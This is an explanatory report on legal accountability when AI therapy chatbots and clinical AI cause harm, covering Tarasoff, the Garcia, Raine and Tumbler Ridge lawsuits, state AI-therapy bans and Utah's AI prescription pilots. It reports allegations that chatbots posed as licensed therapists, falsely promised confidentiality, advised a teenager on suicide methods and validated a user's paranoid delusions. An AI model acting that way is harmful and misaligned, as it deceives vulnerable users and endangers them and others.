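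The trial would have to be large. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups takes about 390 people per group at the end of the trial. If 64% of participants stayed, as in the Kai trial's follow-up, a trial with three groups would have to enroll about 1,830 people in total. Telling a 1% rate of serious harm from a 2% rate would take even more, about 2,300 people per group if nobody dropped out.

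If people did better with a named human than with AI alone, it might be because someone reminded them to do their exercises. A fourth group could get the same amount of human contact from a different person each week. If a familiar human helped more than a series of strangers, that would be good evidence that the improvement was partly due to the relationship itself.

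## Who answers when an AI therapist causes harm

Staff monitored Therabot's conversations with users, but usually no one monitors the conversations when someone confides in a chatbot at home. So if one of those conversations contributes to a death, the family has to work out who is accountable. The law mostly settled that question for human therapists long ago.

### What a human therapist answers to

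A therapist's licensing board can question her about a case, restrict her practice or take away her licence, even if no client has sued her. If her clinic adopts an AI tool, the board can still ask why she relied on it. But no board licenses a wellness app with a chatbot for talking about stress, or a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. State attorneys general come closest to filling this role, because they enforce consumer protection law. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October. But such suits concern how a company treats the public, and rarely how it handled one person's case.

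Malpractice law lets clients claim compensation if a therapist fell below the standard of a reasonably competent professional and harmed them as a result. A clinic's clients keep this claim when the clinic starts using AI. Users of an app or a general chatbot have no such standard, since nobody has settled what a reasonably competent chatbot would do, and the terms of service usually say the product is not treatment. These users have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability.

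Therapists must also keep their conversations with clients confidential. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts can't normally force therapists to reveal what was said. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds the clinic and the company that supplies its software, but generally not an app or chatbot that people choose for themselves. The Federal Trade Commission can punish a company that breaks its own privacy promises, and in 2023 the counselling platform BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million over sharing users' health data with advertisers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal protection of those with a therapist.

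The best-known exception to confidentiality comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who held Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. The Supreme Court of California ruled in 1976 that a therapist who determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning the victim or calling the police. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, and in some other states a therapist may warn but doesn't have to.

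A therapist at a clinic still has this duty when she uses an AI tool, though she may never learn of a threat that a client types into it after hours. No equivalent duty clearly applies to the makers of wellness apps or general chatbots.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. Garcia alleged that the characters had drawn him into an abusive emotional relationship, and that the chatbot had presented itself as a licensed psychotherapist. Her claims included product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025).

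The company replied that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared to call the output protected speech at that stage. She also treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

Product liability appeals to plaintiffs partly because they may not have to prove carelessness, as under the EU directive. They can also argue that the company failed to warn users about the product's risks, which is separate from a therapist's duty to warn a potential victim. And a claim about design may avoid Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that many of the first chatbot cases don't depend on Section 230. OpenAI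 disputes that ChatGPT is a product and calls it a service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) recounts their allegation that ChatGPT had advised their son on suicide methods and offered to help him draft a note. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) also reports their complaint that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm.

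OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death. The company also said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports a further defence, that he misused the product.

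Some of these arguments would help a therapist very little. A client's history of suicidal thoughts is a reason for her to take more care. The history may help OpenAI dispute causation, because it points to other explanations for the death. But it also makes the harm easier to foresee, since by OpenAI's own account the boy had told the chatbot about it. The 100 referrals show that the system often responded to signs of danger, but a licensing board would ask a therapist why she had referred the same client 100 times and tried nothing else.

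In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together Raine and 11 other suits against OpenAI, over the objection of Adam's father, and put them on hold until a judge could take charge of them. In August, a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted more than 50 lawsuits against the company by early September, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in October.

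The petition that the San Francisco Superior Court granted lists the features of ChatGPT's design that the plaintiffs consider dangerous: it remembers intimate details, imitates human empathy, affirms users' emotions, encourages them to keep talking and is available at any hour. The first three resemble what a good counsellor does, and people who like AI support often praise its constant availability. If courts treated warmth or memory as defects in themselves, they would also condemn careful therapy software. Plaintiffs will have a stronger case if they can show that OpenAI combined these features without adequate safeguards for people in crisis.

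### What settlements leave undecided

Garcia and several other families settled with Character.AI and Google in early 2026 on undisclosed terms, before her case went to trial.

A settlement can give a family money years before a verdict would, and it spares them reliving the death in court. But because the case settled, no jury decided whether Character.AI's design was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Judge Conway's ruling also remains a preliminary decision by one trial judge. Other courts may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it, and no appeals court will review it in that case.

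Private settlements also limit what other people can learn. If a therapist settles a malpractice claim, her licensing board can still investigate her and may publish its findings. The insurer must also report the payment to a national database that hospitals and boards consult. No comparable database exists for chatbots, so the next family to sue may have to start again without knowing what the company's engineers were aware of.

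### When the company goes bankrupt

Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Under US law, a bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. Injured people then usually become unsecured creditors, who get paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. A court can also let a buyer take the company's assets free of old claims, which leaves claimants with a share of the sale price.

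Character.AI announced in early December that a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. If, to use invented figures, lenders and bankruptcy costs took $25 million of that and unsecured creditors were owed $70 million, the remaining $7 million or so would pay them about 10 cents on the dollar. A family that had settled but not yet been paid could get the same share. This is the judgment-proof problem, and it explains why plaintiffs look for another defendant that can afford to pay, such as Google.

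Users' conversations were also for sale in Character.AI's bankruptcy. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by consumer groups in which a Character.AI bot posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data. In an earlier notice, the states had also raised the issue of chatbots posing as doctors, according to *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

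Character.AI says it won't transfer the accounts and data of users under 18, but other users' data will go with the platform. A therapist's bankruptcy would not release her from confidentiality, and whoever took over her files would have to protect them too. Chatbot users depend mainly on the company's privacy policy, general privacy law and whatever conditions the bankruptcy court imposes.

### State laws against AI therapy

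Some states have passed laws without waiting for the courts. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. A comparison of the 2025 Illinois and Nevada statutes shows that "ban" is a loose description of these laws.

| | Illinois | Nevada |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What companies may not do | Offer or advertise therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Offer AI specifically programmed to provide mental health care, or claim that an AI system can provide it |
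| What therapists may not do | Let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect emotions | Use AI to provide care directly to clients |
| What therapists may do | Use AI for administration and, with safeguards, for other support such as keeping notes | Use AI for administrative support, and check what it produces |
| Largest fine | $10,000 per violation | $15,000 per violation |
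| Self-help products | Exempt if they don't claim to offer therapy | Exempt if they don't claim to offer professional care |

In both states, the person or company that breaks the rule pays the fine, and the money goes to the state rather than the client. A Nevada therapist who misuses AI can also face professional discipline.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT probably fall outside Nevada's law in most cases, because they aren't specifically programmed to provide therapy. A chatbot that told users it was a therapist could still break the law's rule against such claims. Illinois defines therapy more broadly, as services that diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, so a regulator might argue that some of ChatGPT's conversations qualify. OpenAI could reply that it doesn't offer them as therapy.

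The laws therefore most restrict products openly marketed as therapy. A company that builds a therapy chatbot with clinicians and tests it in a trial would have trouble selling it in Illinois, while one that calls a similar chatbot a companion might not. The second company's users may be just as distressed and have fewer safeguards. The bans can stop false claims, which is worthwhile given what Character.AI's bots told people, but they can't stop anyone from asking a general chatbot for help. They may also deny people on long waiting lists some of the modest benefits seen in trials.

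### The Food and Drug Administration

Federal regulation also depends on what a company claims. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. An app marketed as a treatment for depression needs FDA review, with some exceptions. One marketed as a way to relax usually counts as a low-risk wellness product, which the agency mostly does not regulate. General chatbots also fall outside FDA regulation as long as their makers don't market them as treatment, although many people use them that way.

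The FDA has authorised a few mental health apps that don't use generative AI. Rejoyn, authorised in 2024, is a prescription app that gives adults with depression a fixed programme of exercises to use alongside their medication. When an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices in November 2025, the agency had not authorised any for mental health. These devices are harder to review because their replies can't all be tested in advance and a developer may change the underlying model after the trial.

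FDA review could prevent some harm, but it doesn't compensate people who are harmed, and it can even make compensation harder to get. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many claims under state law. Mental health apps have generally reached the market through less demanding routes, which leave patients a better chance of being able to sue.

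### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then six people at her former school. She also killed herself. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff banned the account and debated whether to alert the police, but the company decided not to, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). She later opened a second account.

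Victims and families sued OpenAI in California, and British Columbia followed in September. The province claims that one call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It also alleges that safety staff recommended the call and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

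OpenAI first argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases because they involve local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In a later motion, it said that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn. The court made an unredacted version public on 7 December (IT之家, 2026, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*). OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs complain about how ChatGPT answered her other requests, which those totals don't show.

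Even a therapist might not have been liable for staying silent. In California, she would have to know of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and there may not be one in a description of gun violence. The full chat logs might contain something more specific. But a therapist worried enough to end treatment would probably have done more than that. She could have asked what the client meant, arranged a session for the next day or spoken to a colleague. Banning the account ended OpenAI's contact with the user through that account but did nothing to address the danger.

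This case also differs from one in which software alone made a fatal decision, because people at OpenAI considered what to do and can explain why they did it. Altman has apologised publicly for not alerting the police. Whether he and the company must also answer in court depends on a duty that judges have yet to recognise.

### Other people at risk

Several other suits concern harm to third parties. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. It has also invoked free speech as a defense. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one victim's widow disputes that defense.

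The killing of Suzanne Adams is closer to Tarasoff, because the alleged danger centred on one person. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Her estate's suit is among the coordinated cases in San Francisco. His estate is suing separately in federal court. A judge refused in April to dismiss or pause that case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

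Courts can also protect someone without ordering a warning. In April 2026 a woman told a California court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fuelled his delusions. The judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was much less intrusive than sending his conversations to the police, but it depended on the woman already knowing she was in danger.

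### The privacy argument against a duty to warn

A therapist might see 30 clients a week, while ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Suppose one user in 10 million is planning an attack, and an automated system catches 90% of attackers but wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000. With 700 million users, it would catch 63 of the 70 attackers and flag about 70,000 innocent people. If human reviewers cleared 99% of the innocent people and none of the attackers, the company would still report about 700 innocent people to the police.

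Some of the people reported to the police would be novelists, and others would be describing violent thoughts they had no intention of acting on. A police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. If people expect one, they may stop confiding in the chatbot, including those who have told nobody else.

Therapists faced the same objection after Tarasoff. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states and found that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients increased homicides by about 5%. He suggested that patients might hide violent thoughts, or that therapists might avoid patients who had them. One comparison between states isn't conclusive, but it should make lawmakers cautious about assuming that more warnings mean fewer deaths. In the Tarasoff case itself, the psychologist called the police, but his patient still killed Tatiana Tarasoff.

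Relying on privacy is awkward for OpenAI because it already scans conversations, and in August 2025 it said that it might report imminent threats of serious physical harm to others, though not self-harm. Privacy can also protect the company. OpenAI refused to give British Columbia the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). It later cited privacy law when it asked the court to keep her conversations sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the request on 3 December and allowed only narrow redactions, according to Bot Mutiny.

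Under Tarasoff, a therapist's duty to protect others covers dangers the therapist should have recognised. Applying that standard to chatbots would push companies to monitor all their users closely. A duty limited to dangers the companies actually knew about would avoid that, but would give them a reason to stop looking for danger.

One compromise would apply the duty only when human reviewers have judged a threat serious enough to ban the user. The reviewers would then have to consider reporting it to the police and record their reasons if they decided not to. Companies would also have to maintain a basic level of review. The compromise would have covered the June 2025 decision without exposing many more conversations to human readers. It would also give families and regulators a record to examine, though it would still lead to some mistaken reports.

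Contacting someone with the user's consent is a better way to deal with suicide risk. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts that can tell parents if its system detects acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. Adults could similarly name a friend or relative for the company to contact in a crisis. That wouldn't stop someone who is planning to hurt others, because they could choose not to name anyone.

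## Who answers when an AI nurse or other clinical AI errs

Unlike most people who confide in a chatbot at home, a patient harmed by a hospital's AI system can usually name a licensed professional who was involved. But that professional may not have made the decision, or been able to tell that it was wrong. The clinician, the hospital and the developer therefore each have some reason to say another is responsible.

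### What a nurse's licence requires

In a Texas case decided in 1983, a doctor told a nurse named Lunsford to send a man with chest pain to a hospital 24 miles away. The man died on the way. The state nursing board suspended her licence for a year, and an appeals court upheld the suspension because neither a doctor's order nor hospital policy relieved her of her own duty to the patient. Texas rules now require nurses to query any order they have reason to think is inaccurate or harmful, and to tell the prescriber if they decide not to carry it out.

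Nurses must also take a concern to someone more senior when a doctor doesn't respond. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost part of his leg after a doctor put his plaster cast on too tightly. The Supreme Court of Illinois upheld a verdict against the hospital. It said the jury could have found that competent nurses would have noticed the poor circulation, told the doctor, and told hospital management if he did nothing.

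Task lists are badly suited to these duties. "Administer medications" is a task, but refusing to administer one is an exception to it.

Personal accountability can also be harsh. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, took the wrong drug from an automated cabinet and gave it to a patient, who died. She reported her mistake, but the nursing board revoked her licence and a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital, although Vaught said staff there routinely had to override the cabinet's safeguards.

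Some of the instructions that nurses have to question now come from software. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told the Associated Press in 2025 about a patient his hospital's computer system had flagged for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The protocol called for a large dose of fluids straight away. Hart realised that the patient was on dialysis, so the fluids could be dangerous. His supervisor told him to follow the protocol, but a doctor who happened to be nearby stepped in.

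An AI nurse could question orders too, and it might catch some errors that a tired person would miss. But Hart resisted his own employer, and his licence gave him a reason to. An AI nurse would have more trouble doing that, because a hospital can configure its software to follow the protocol every time.

### What AI nurses do

The best-known maker of AI nurses, Hippocratic AI, sells voice agents that phone patients to prepare them for appointments, check on them after they leave hospital and remind them to take their medicines. It once advertised them at $9 an hour. The company says its agents don't diagnose and that they pass worrying calls to a human nurse. The nurse therefore supervises only the calls that the software flags.

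Most of the evidence on errors in these calls comes from the company. In 2025 it reported that more than 6,000 clinicians had assessed about 307,000 test calls, and that its latest system gave correct medical advice 99.38% of the time. At that rate, a million real calls would include about 6,200 with incorrect advice, though much of it might be harmless. The clinicians played the patients in the test calls, and they may have been easier to understand than real patients who are frightened, confused or hard of hearing.

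Independent researchers have studied monitoring software more closely. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis warning system, made by the records company Epic, on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic has since revised the system, so the numbers are out of date, but hospitals relied on the software for years before outsiders published how often it was wrong.

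### Unions and title laws

National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, objects that employers use clinical AI to overrule nurses' judgement and to justify employing fewer nurses. In its 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses, 60% did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Where software rated how much care patients needed, 69% of nurses said its ratings differed from their assessments. The survey doesn't show whose assessments were right, nurses who dislike AI may have been more likely to respond, and the union has an interest in protecting jobs. Hospitals reply that they are short of nurses, and that AI can make calls nobody currently has time to make.

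A 2025 Oregon law prohibits any non-human entity, including an AI agent, from using the title "nurse". A California law passed the same year also covers wording and design that imply a licensed person is providing the care, and it lets licensing boards enforce the rule against AI companies.

These laws should help patients understand who they are talking to. They do little about responsibility for errors, because a company can rename its product a "care agent" and have it make the same calls.

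### How liability falls today

Suppose a triage tool rates a woman's chest pain as low risk, a nurse leaves her in the waiting room, and she has a heart attack. Her lawyer could blame the nurse for not seeing how ill she was, the hospital for relying on the tool, or the developer for selling a defective product. If the nurse were found liable, the hospital would normally pay as the nurse's employer.

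When a clinical AI errs, its developer will probably argue that a professional made the final decision. This defense has worked at least once. In an Alabama wrongful death case about a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

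Patients may also struggle to get information about how an AI product works or to prove that it caused a bad outcome, says Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted in Medical Brief. Defendants may blame one another or have contracts that shift liability between them. Michelle Mello of Stanford, who worked on the same report as Cohen, thinks the courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues. But courts have had little practice with modern AI. In 2024, Mello and Neel Guha analysed more than 800 US cases about software and injury. Most concerned older kinds of software, and many had nothing to do with health care.

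The law may also start to penalise clinicians for not using AI. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may evolve to include AI use. A nurse could then be at fault for ignoring a type of AI alert that nurses didn't have ten years earlier.

### How mock jurors judge clinicians

To find out how a jury might judge a doctor who receives AI advice, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer presented 2,000 US adults in a 2021 study with an invented case in which a doctor's treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard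 care did not protect doctors in the same way.

In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In the version about a brain bleed, the share who sided with the patient depended heavily on the AI:

| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
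| AI found the bleed | 73% |
| AI found the bleed, but its alerts are often false | 49% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. A hospital that buys an AI system may therefore increase its radiologists' legal risk without changing how well they read scans, because the system records each time they disagree with it. Some radiologists will probably protect themselves by ordering extra tests whenever the AI flags something.

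Based on the last row, one remedy may be to tell jurors how often the AI gives false alarms. A lawyer can do that only if someone has measured the rate and made it available.

These participants read short summaries and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate together. Neither experiment was about nurses, who often have less authority than doctors to overrule a system. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports advice for physicians that also applies to nurses. A team led by the law professor Nicholson Price recommends learning when to trust a particular tool and pressing employers to vet tools rigorously before buying them.

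### The standoff over agents

AI agents carry out a series of actions without waiting for approval, which makes it harder to say that a clinician made the decision. Brian Anderson heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group that develops standards for medical AI. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, a Newsweek report (Tanner, 2026), he describes "a standoff" between health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will control the agents and be responsible for them.

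Anderson says that in most states health care providers are liable when something goes wrong, whether or not they used AI. Hospitals worry about AI agents in high-risk uses, where clinicians may not know why an agent did something. Hospitals also fear that an agent could leave the hospital's protected systems and expose patients' records.

The AI laboratory that supplies an agent's model and the hospital that uses the agent each control part of what it does. Suppose an agent that books follow-up appointments starts cancelling them when patients don't answer the phone. If this began after the laboratory updated the model, the laboratory is the obvious party to answer for it. If the hospital had told the agent to keep clinics full and given it permission to cancel, the hospital looks more responsible. Finding out which happened requires records from both, so contract terms on who keeps those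 records and who must hand them over could matter as much as terms on who pays.

### The American Medical Association's framework

At the end of October 2026, the AMA set out a framework that gives distinct duties to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The AMA thinks it unfair to rely on physicians to keep AI errors from reaching patients, since physicians don't control much of how others build and deploy AI. The underlying principle, Tanner reports, is that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent or limit the harm.

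That principle is sensible, but under it, different parties would answer for different failures. A developer knows most about how it trained and tested a model. A hospital can see what happens to its patients afterwards and might notice that the tool works badly on its own wards. The nurse at the bedside may be the only one who can see that a patient is on dialysis.

*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also criticises indemnification clauses in developers' contracts. In such a clause, one party promises to cover another's losses. Suppose a court orders a developer to pay $700,000 to an injured patient and a clinic to pay $300,000. If the clinic has agreed to indemnify the developer, it pays the full $1 million. Its malpractice insurer may refuse to cover the extra $700,000, because many policies exclude liability that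 the policyholder took on by contract.

*Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor*, a 2026 KevinMD opinion piece, argues that vendor terms that "assume nothing, disclaim everything" suited software that scheduled appointments but don't suit software that writes a suicide risk assessment. It warns developers that careful clinicians will eventually read such terms and stop trusting them.

Large buyers can sometimes reverse these terms. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from a company that insures nurses, calls this a buyer's market. It advises bargaining for indemnification by the developer, adequate insurance and an agreement that the usual disclaimers won't apply. A hospital chain may be able to get all that, but a nurse practitioner who runs her own clinic probably has to accept the developer's standard terms.

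### The request for a liability shield

In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, it also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital or insurer requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors.

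Without the insurance requirement, the shield would risk leaving patients with less compensation. Suppose a court values an injury at $1 million and divides the blame equally between a doctor and a developer, each liable only for their own share. The doctor's insurer pays $500,000, but the developer has no insurance and only $300,000, so the patient gets $800,000. If the law shields the doctor and makes the developer liable for everything, the patient gets $300,000. If the developer is properly insured, the patient gets the full $1 million under either rule.

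The shield's effect would also depend on what "as intended" means. If a product's instructions tell physicians to verify every recommendation, a physician who misses an error has arguably not used it as intended, and the shield would protect almost no one. But if physicians can approve a recommendation without reading it and still be using the product as intended, the shield would remove one of their reasons to read it. The AMA's argument is strongest when physicians cannot check the recommendation. Bettelheim gives the example of an AI system that uses incomplete laboratory results to make a plausible recommendation, which the physician may have no way to verify.

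Hospitals generally agree that developers should monitor how their systems perform, since it can be hard to find flaws in a system whose workings are hidden. This position suits hospitals, but it doesn't settle who should monitor what only the hospital can see. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring products after they go on sale if the burden is out of proportion to the risk. That is reasonable for a tool that drafts letters, but monitoring may be the only way to learn that a tool that decides who sees a doctor first has started to fail.

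### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has tried to settle some of these questions by contract. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company and the relevant regulator to suspend particular rules temporarily. In January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in the state. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

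A patient photographs a pill bottle or label and proves their identity. The AI checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent test results. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 drugs are eligible. They include blood thinners and antidepressants, so a wrong renewal could do serious harm.

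In October Utah also let Nolla Health's AI issue new prescriptions, but only for acne and only from a short list of topical treatments. Both companies reduce human review in stages. The Doctronic figures below come from Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and the Nolla figures come from Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

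| Stage | Who decides | Who can notice an error | Who is likely to pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctronic, first 250 patients | A physician, on the AI's recommendation | The physician beforehand; then the pharmacist and patient | Doctronic or the physician, through their insurers |
| Doctronic, next 1,000 | The AI | The pharmacist and patient; a physician afterwards | Mainly Doctronic |
| Doctronic, after that | The AI | The pharmacist and patient; a physician for 5–10% of renewals | Mainly Doctronic |
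| Nolla, first 100 patients | A physician, on the AI's recommendation | The physician beforehand; then the pharmacist and patient | Nolla or the physician |
| Nolla, up to the 500th | The AI | The pharmacist and patient; a physician afterwards | Mainly Nolla |
| Nolla, after that | The AI | The pharmacist and patient; a physician for a weekly sample | Mainly Nolla |

The last column is a prediction, since no court has ruled on either pilot. (The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes Doctronic's first stage as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would mean many more reviews than the agreement requires.)

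### Who can notice a bad renewal

The early reviews are better at finding common errors than rare ones. If physicians found no dangerous errors among Doctronic's first 250 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or about 3% if they found none among Nolla's first 100. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 22% chance of appearing among Doctronic's first 250 patients and a 71% chance among its first 1,250. Nolla's smaller numbers are easier to defend because an acne cream is much less dangerous than a blood thinner. But Nolla's AI also has to get the diagnosis right, while Doctronic's can start from another clinician's decision.

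Reviewers can miss errors too, particularly when they have come to expect the AI to be right. They may also lack facts they need. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should need access to health records from a patient's regular provider. Without those records, both the system and the physician who reviews its work could depend on the patient to remember that a blood test had shown kidney trouble.

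Pharmacists become more important as physicians withdraw. The agreement requires Doctronic to tell pharmacists which renewals came from AI, and they can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician. Drug Topics (2026) includes a quote pointing out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while the AI can't. But a pharmacist who has to make such checks for every AI renewal takes on part of the doctor's job, probably without extra pay.

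Dinsmore says Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends two minutes on each review, reviewing every renewal would cost $5 apiece, more than the fee. Reviewing 10% would cost an average of 50 cents per renewal, so the company has a strong commercial reason to reach the final stage.

### Who answers in Utah

Utah's agreement with Doctronic preserves patients' right to sue. But the state's licensing division promises not to discipline a clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber on AI renewals and who has no direct contact with the patient or other providers. A physician who reviews a renewal in the first stage does more than that, so the promise probably doesn't cover her mistakes. In the later stages, a prescription can carry the name of a doctor who won't have to explain it to the division. The patient then loses much of the professional accountability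 that a doctor's name on a prescription normally implies.

Doctronic can lose the state's protection if it breaks the agreement, and either the company or the Office can end the pilot at any time. These terms give the state power over Doctronic, but not the same power a nursing board has over a nurse's conduct in a particular case.

Anderson told Newsweek that Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance, which may suggest that technology companies expect to share liability. The agreement requires the company to have "financial resources" but doesn't set a minimum amount of insurance. It also requires Doctronic to cover any claims against the state agencies that approved the pilot.

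Nolla's agreement is slightly less reassuring than Doctronic's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says that it doesn't stop users from seeking legal remedies if they are "physically harmed", except where it grants the company relief. Doctronic's version refers to anyone who is harmed. The narrower wording doesn't abolish other claims, but it could give Nolla an argument against a patient who sued over, say, leaked photographs of her face.

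### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterward. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the board's role is advisory. It also suggested that the members had sidestepped the state's open meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

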